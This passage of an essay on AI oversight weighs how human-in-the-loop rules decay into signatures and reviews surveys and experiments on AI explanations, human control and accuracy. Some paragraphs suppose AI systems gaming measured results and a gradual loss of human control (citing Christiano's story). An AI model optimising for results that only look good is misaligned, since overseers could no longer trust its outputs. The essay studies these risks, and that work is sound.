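On the hopeful view, rules can outlast competition because they bind all competitors at once, as circuit breakers on stock exchanges do. Schulman's subway conductors are evidence for this view, though he mentions them as a warning. A rule or agreement can keep a person at work long after a machine could replace them, as long as an organised group wants it to.

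But on the subway it is a job that has lasted. The conductors' union can see whether a conductor is on the train, and its members lose wages if there isn't one. Nobody has a comparable interest in whether a purchasing manager understood page 2,300. This is the best argument for the opposite view, that rules requiring a human decision end up producing only a signature. An organisation under pressure will cut back on whatever inspectors don't check, and the easiest thing for them to check is whether a person is present.

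Having a person in the role does not guarantee that the person does the work. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Each case would still have met a legal requirement for a human grader.

Somebody outside the organisation can slow this decay if they have a reason to check what the human sign-off involved and the means to do so. In the SCHUFA case, OQ had a personal stake, a right to complain and a court that examined what happened in practice. Utah's licensing board, which pressed the state to tighten its prescribing pilot, had professional standing and access to the agreement. Such a person is usually missing for purchasing plans, investments and military targeting, either because the harm is spread thinly across many people or because the records are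 secret.

Regulators could also change what they measure. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An inspector can test that more directly than a reviewer's state of mind. For example, a regulator could test a bank's loan reviewers with planted errors and withdraw permission if the reviewers caught too few. None of the rules above clearly requires such a test, although the technical standards for Article 14 could still add one.

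These methods work best inside one legal system. A European regulator can test every bank it supervises with the same planted errors, but it cannot test a foreign army or a company that moves abroad. There, human control depends on promises that other countries cannot see being kept, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to take its own people out of the loop first.

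## What experts expect and what the public would accept

Rules that require a human decision tend to last when somebody outside the organisation wants to keep them. Surveys give some idea of how many people want such rules, and of whether experts expect AI systems to be able to explain themselves. The results are easy to misread because a small change in a question can greatly change the answers.

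### Researchers' forecasts about explanations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 912 answered a question about whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's particular choice. "True reasons" meant that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision is right.

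Only 20% of respondents gave better than even odds that AI would give truthful explanations by 2028. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full range of answers in the 2025 journal version, which has the same title. Of the respondents, 26% thought such explanations very unlikely (a chance below 10%), 35% unlikely (10% to 40%), 20% about even, 15% likely and 5% very likely. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported that only 5% expected truthful explanations by 2028, which leaves out the 15% who thought them likely.

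Respondents were more optimistic about 2043, with a median answer of an even chance, but that question was also easier. It was whether people could trust "at least some" leading systems to explain their actions accurately, with no mention of internal decision-making or human understanding. One well-explained system among many opaque ones would be enough for a "yes". Nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the extra 15 years and how much from the wording.

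Wording affected answers elsewhere in the survey. One group gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group gave a median 10% chance that this will happen because people can't control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

About 15% of the invited researchers took part. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, gives reasons in its *FAQ* to think this did not distort the results much. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the organisers paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may still overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.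 If that happened here, doubts about explanations may be more common among AI researchers than the survey suggests.

AI researchers are also not expert forecasters. Their combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's system solved one within three. We can't infer from that mistake whether they might be too optimistic or too pessimistic about explanations, since faster progress could bring reasoning that is harder to follow or better tools for following it.

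The doubters look right so far, though 2028 is still more than a year away. In late 2026, models' written reasoning still often omits what influenced their answers, and the tools for reading their internal activity are not yet reliable. A tool that worked well in a company's laboratory would fulfil the more hopeful forecast only if users could benefit from it.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main findings from 1,580 respondents. They gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the previous survey. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. The report gives no figure for explanations, so it doesn't show whether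 researchers had become more hopeful about them.

### A canvass about control in 2035

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked a question closer to the institution assumption. It was whether, by 2035, the design of AI-powered systems would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that matter in their lives (Elon University, *Credited Responses*, 2023). Of those who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

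These percentages describe only the people who replied. The organisers canvassed internet experts and "highly engaged netizens". There is no complete list of such people from which to draw a random sample, so nobody can calculate how far the result might be from the views of experts in general. People with strong opinions were probably also more willing to accept an invitation to write an essay. A different set of invitations could easily have produced a majority for the other answer. Some people didn't reply to the survey of AI authors either, but it at least began with a defined group and tried to contact everyone in it.

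Respondents also had to answer yes or no, even if they were unsure. Elon University describes the 44% as those who "hope or expect" that people will have easy control, so the figure may include people who hope for it but don't expect it.

The respondents' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Many wrote that the companies and governments that own these systems have little incentive to give users control, or that people will give it up for convenience. Paul Jones, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, pointed out that people can override a search engine's default settings but don't. Others thought the systems would be too complex, sometimes even for their creators, which is the only one of these reasons that concerns opacity.

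Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future expected that the most common situation in 2035 would be people wrongly believing they are in control. In an essay in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, he describes people who can choose freely from a list of options but have no say in what goes on it. The hospital's purchasing manager would be in this position if the system offered her five plans but left out the one she would have wanted. Henry Brady, a professor at Berkeley, was more hopeful and expected tremendous demand for ways to keep the most important decisions under human control.

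By late 2026 there was some evidence for both answers. Designers of coding agents have given users a good deal of control, since the agents ask for permission and let users interrupt them. Many experienced users let the agents run without asking, but the canvass asked about design, so a control that everyone ignores would still count towards a "yes" in 2035. On the other side, people subject to a decision, such as loan applicants, seldom have any settings to change, and the EU has postponed its requirement that developers design high-risk systems for effective oversight.

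### What people want when an explanation is free

The public knows less than researchers about what AI systems will be able to do, but it can influence how institutions use them. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 150 Americans through Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. They described three kinds of AI system. The first can't accurately say how it reached its decision. The second can, but its reasoning may feel foreign to people. The third explains itself accurately and reasons as a thoughtful, informed person would.

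Most participants (86.6%) said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like system if all three systems were equally accurate. This was an easy question to say yes to, since one imagined case was enough. Participants then considered 16 specific uses, and a clear majority chose the human-like system for only five of them, including moral advice, bail decisions and military targeting. For software faults, investment risk and credit card fraud, they leaned towards the system whose reasoning was foreign but explained. Many had no preference about which system predicts the weather.

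Participants also ranked systems for allocating kidneys and for deciding whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident. They ranked a system that reasoned like a human but that they could not modify above an easily understood system that they could modify but that did not reason like a human. Familiar reasoning apparently mattered more to them than the power to correct it. This preference would be a poor basis for oversight, because someone who recognises a mistake also needs a way to change the outcome.

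Every comparison between the systems assumed equal accuracy, so respondents could choose the one with explanations without giving up any accuracy. In the scenario where people lose control, the opaque system gets better results, and the survey didn't include that choice. Keswani and colleagues accept that a dramatic difference in accuracy could be reason enough to prefer one system. Respondents were also told that the explanations were accurate, which no developer can yet guarantee for a large language model.

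### What people will give up for an explanation

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues studied how people weigh explanations against accuracy in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Across seven studies with about 2,500 participants, people wanted AI decisions to be explainable, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. But when they had to choose between explanations and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same cases. These preferences can be consistent. A patient who needs a kidney has good reason to want both, and to choose accuracy if she can't have both because it gives her a better chance of survival.

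Participants in hypothetical choices like these can rely on the accuracy figures the researchers give them, but a hospital has to measure accuracy itself. If the goal assumption is true, the system with the best measured results may be the one best at making its results look good, and a public that put accuracy first would choose it.

Participants also have nothing at stake in hypothetical choices. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* summarises an experiment that used small sums of real money. Online participants acted as loan officers and reviewed profiles of people seeking $10,000 loans. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others could earn $1, depending on whether the loan was repaid. Before deciding, participants could look at an AI system's prediction and, separately, an explanation of it.

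Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation (the published figures imply about 54% versus 45%). They were especially likely to avoid it when the experimenters presented it as a check on sensitive features such as race and gender. An explanation could reveal that the profitable choice relied on a borrower's race, and people who didn't look could take the profit with a clearer conscience. When explanations did reveal this, participants became more likely to divide the loans equally.

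A second experiment measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Participants named the highest price they would pay, and a random draw set the actual price. They bought the explanation only if that price was no higher than the one they had named, so they had no reason to misstate its value to them. Their offers fell by 25.6% after they received private information, even though that information made the explanation more useful. A short tutorial raised offers by 23.7%, which suggests that participants had misjudged the explanation's value.

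So people will give up some money for an explanation, but they don't reliably recognise when they need one. If the purchasing manager heard that a supplier was about to close its only factory, she would have more reason to find out how much the plan relied on that supplier, but she might feel that she already knew enough. The sums in these experiments were tiny, and the participants were not professional lenders. Their choices are still closer to an organisation's than survey answers are, because people who wanted the prediction could get it without the explanation.

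### Whether public demand would restrain institutions

In the lending experiment, third parties could penalise the loan officers, and they took 13.3% of the earnings of officers who had a stake in repayment and accepted biased recommendations. Penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender influenced the risk assessment. People may therefore punish deliberate ignorance in others even if they would choose it themselves in the same job. But these third parties knew what each officer had declined to read, whereas the hospital's patients don't know that the purchasing plan exists or how much of it the manager has read.

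Public unease about AI is widespread. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, only 17% of American adults expected AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 56% of AI experts. A politician could win votes by appealing to that unease, but it doesn't show that people want any particular rule. Researchers would not all support restraint. In the December 2024 survey, 34% said faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress, and 29% said the current pace.

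Suppose an opaque system reduced deaths in a hospital from five to three per 1,000 patients. A politician who wanted to ban it would have to justify two extra deaths per 1,000 to preserve explanations that few patients would read. The studies by Nussberger and colleagues suggest that most voters would not support the ban. A legal right to an explanation could restrain the hospital more than majority opinion in a survey, because a single patient can enforce it in court.

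This modestly supports the institution assumption. Opinion is directly relevant because voters, customers and staff help decide what organisations can do without a backlash. The assumption would be weaker if people repeatedly chose worse results in exchange for reasons they could follow, even when their own money or health was at stake.

Opinion is much weaker evidence about the other two assumptions, because a system's goals don't depend on what people believe about them. In the 2023 survey, 54% of researchers said the possibility that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. That is a good reason to test for the problem, but the tests are still necessary. Even a correct forecast about explanations in 2028 wouldn't settle the communication assumption, because the manager could know the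 system's true reasons for a five-year contract and still be unable to tell whether the contract is a good one.

Demand for explanations will probably be strongest after a visible failure, when patients have died or money has disappeared and nobody can say why. In Christiano's story, people respond to early failures of this kind. By the end, the reports look good and the products are excellent, so the public has little reason to ask for an explanation.
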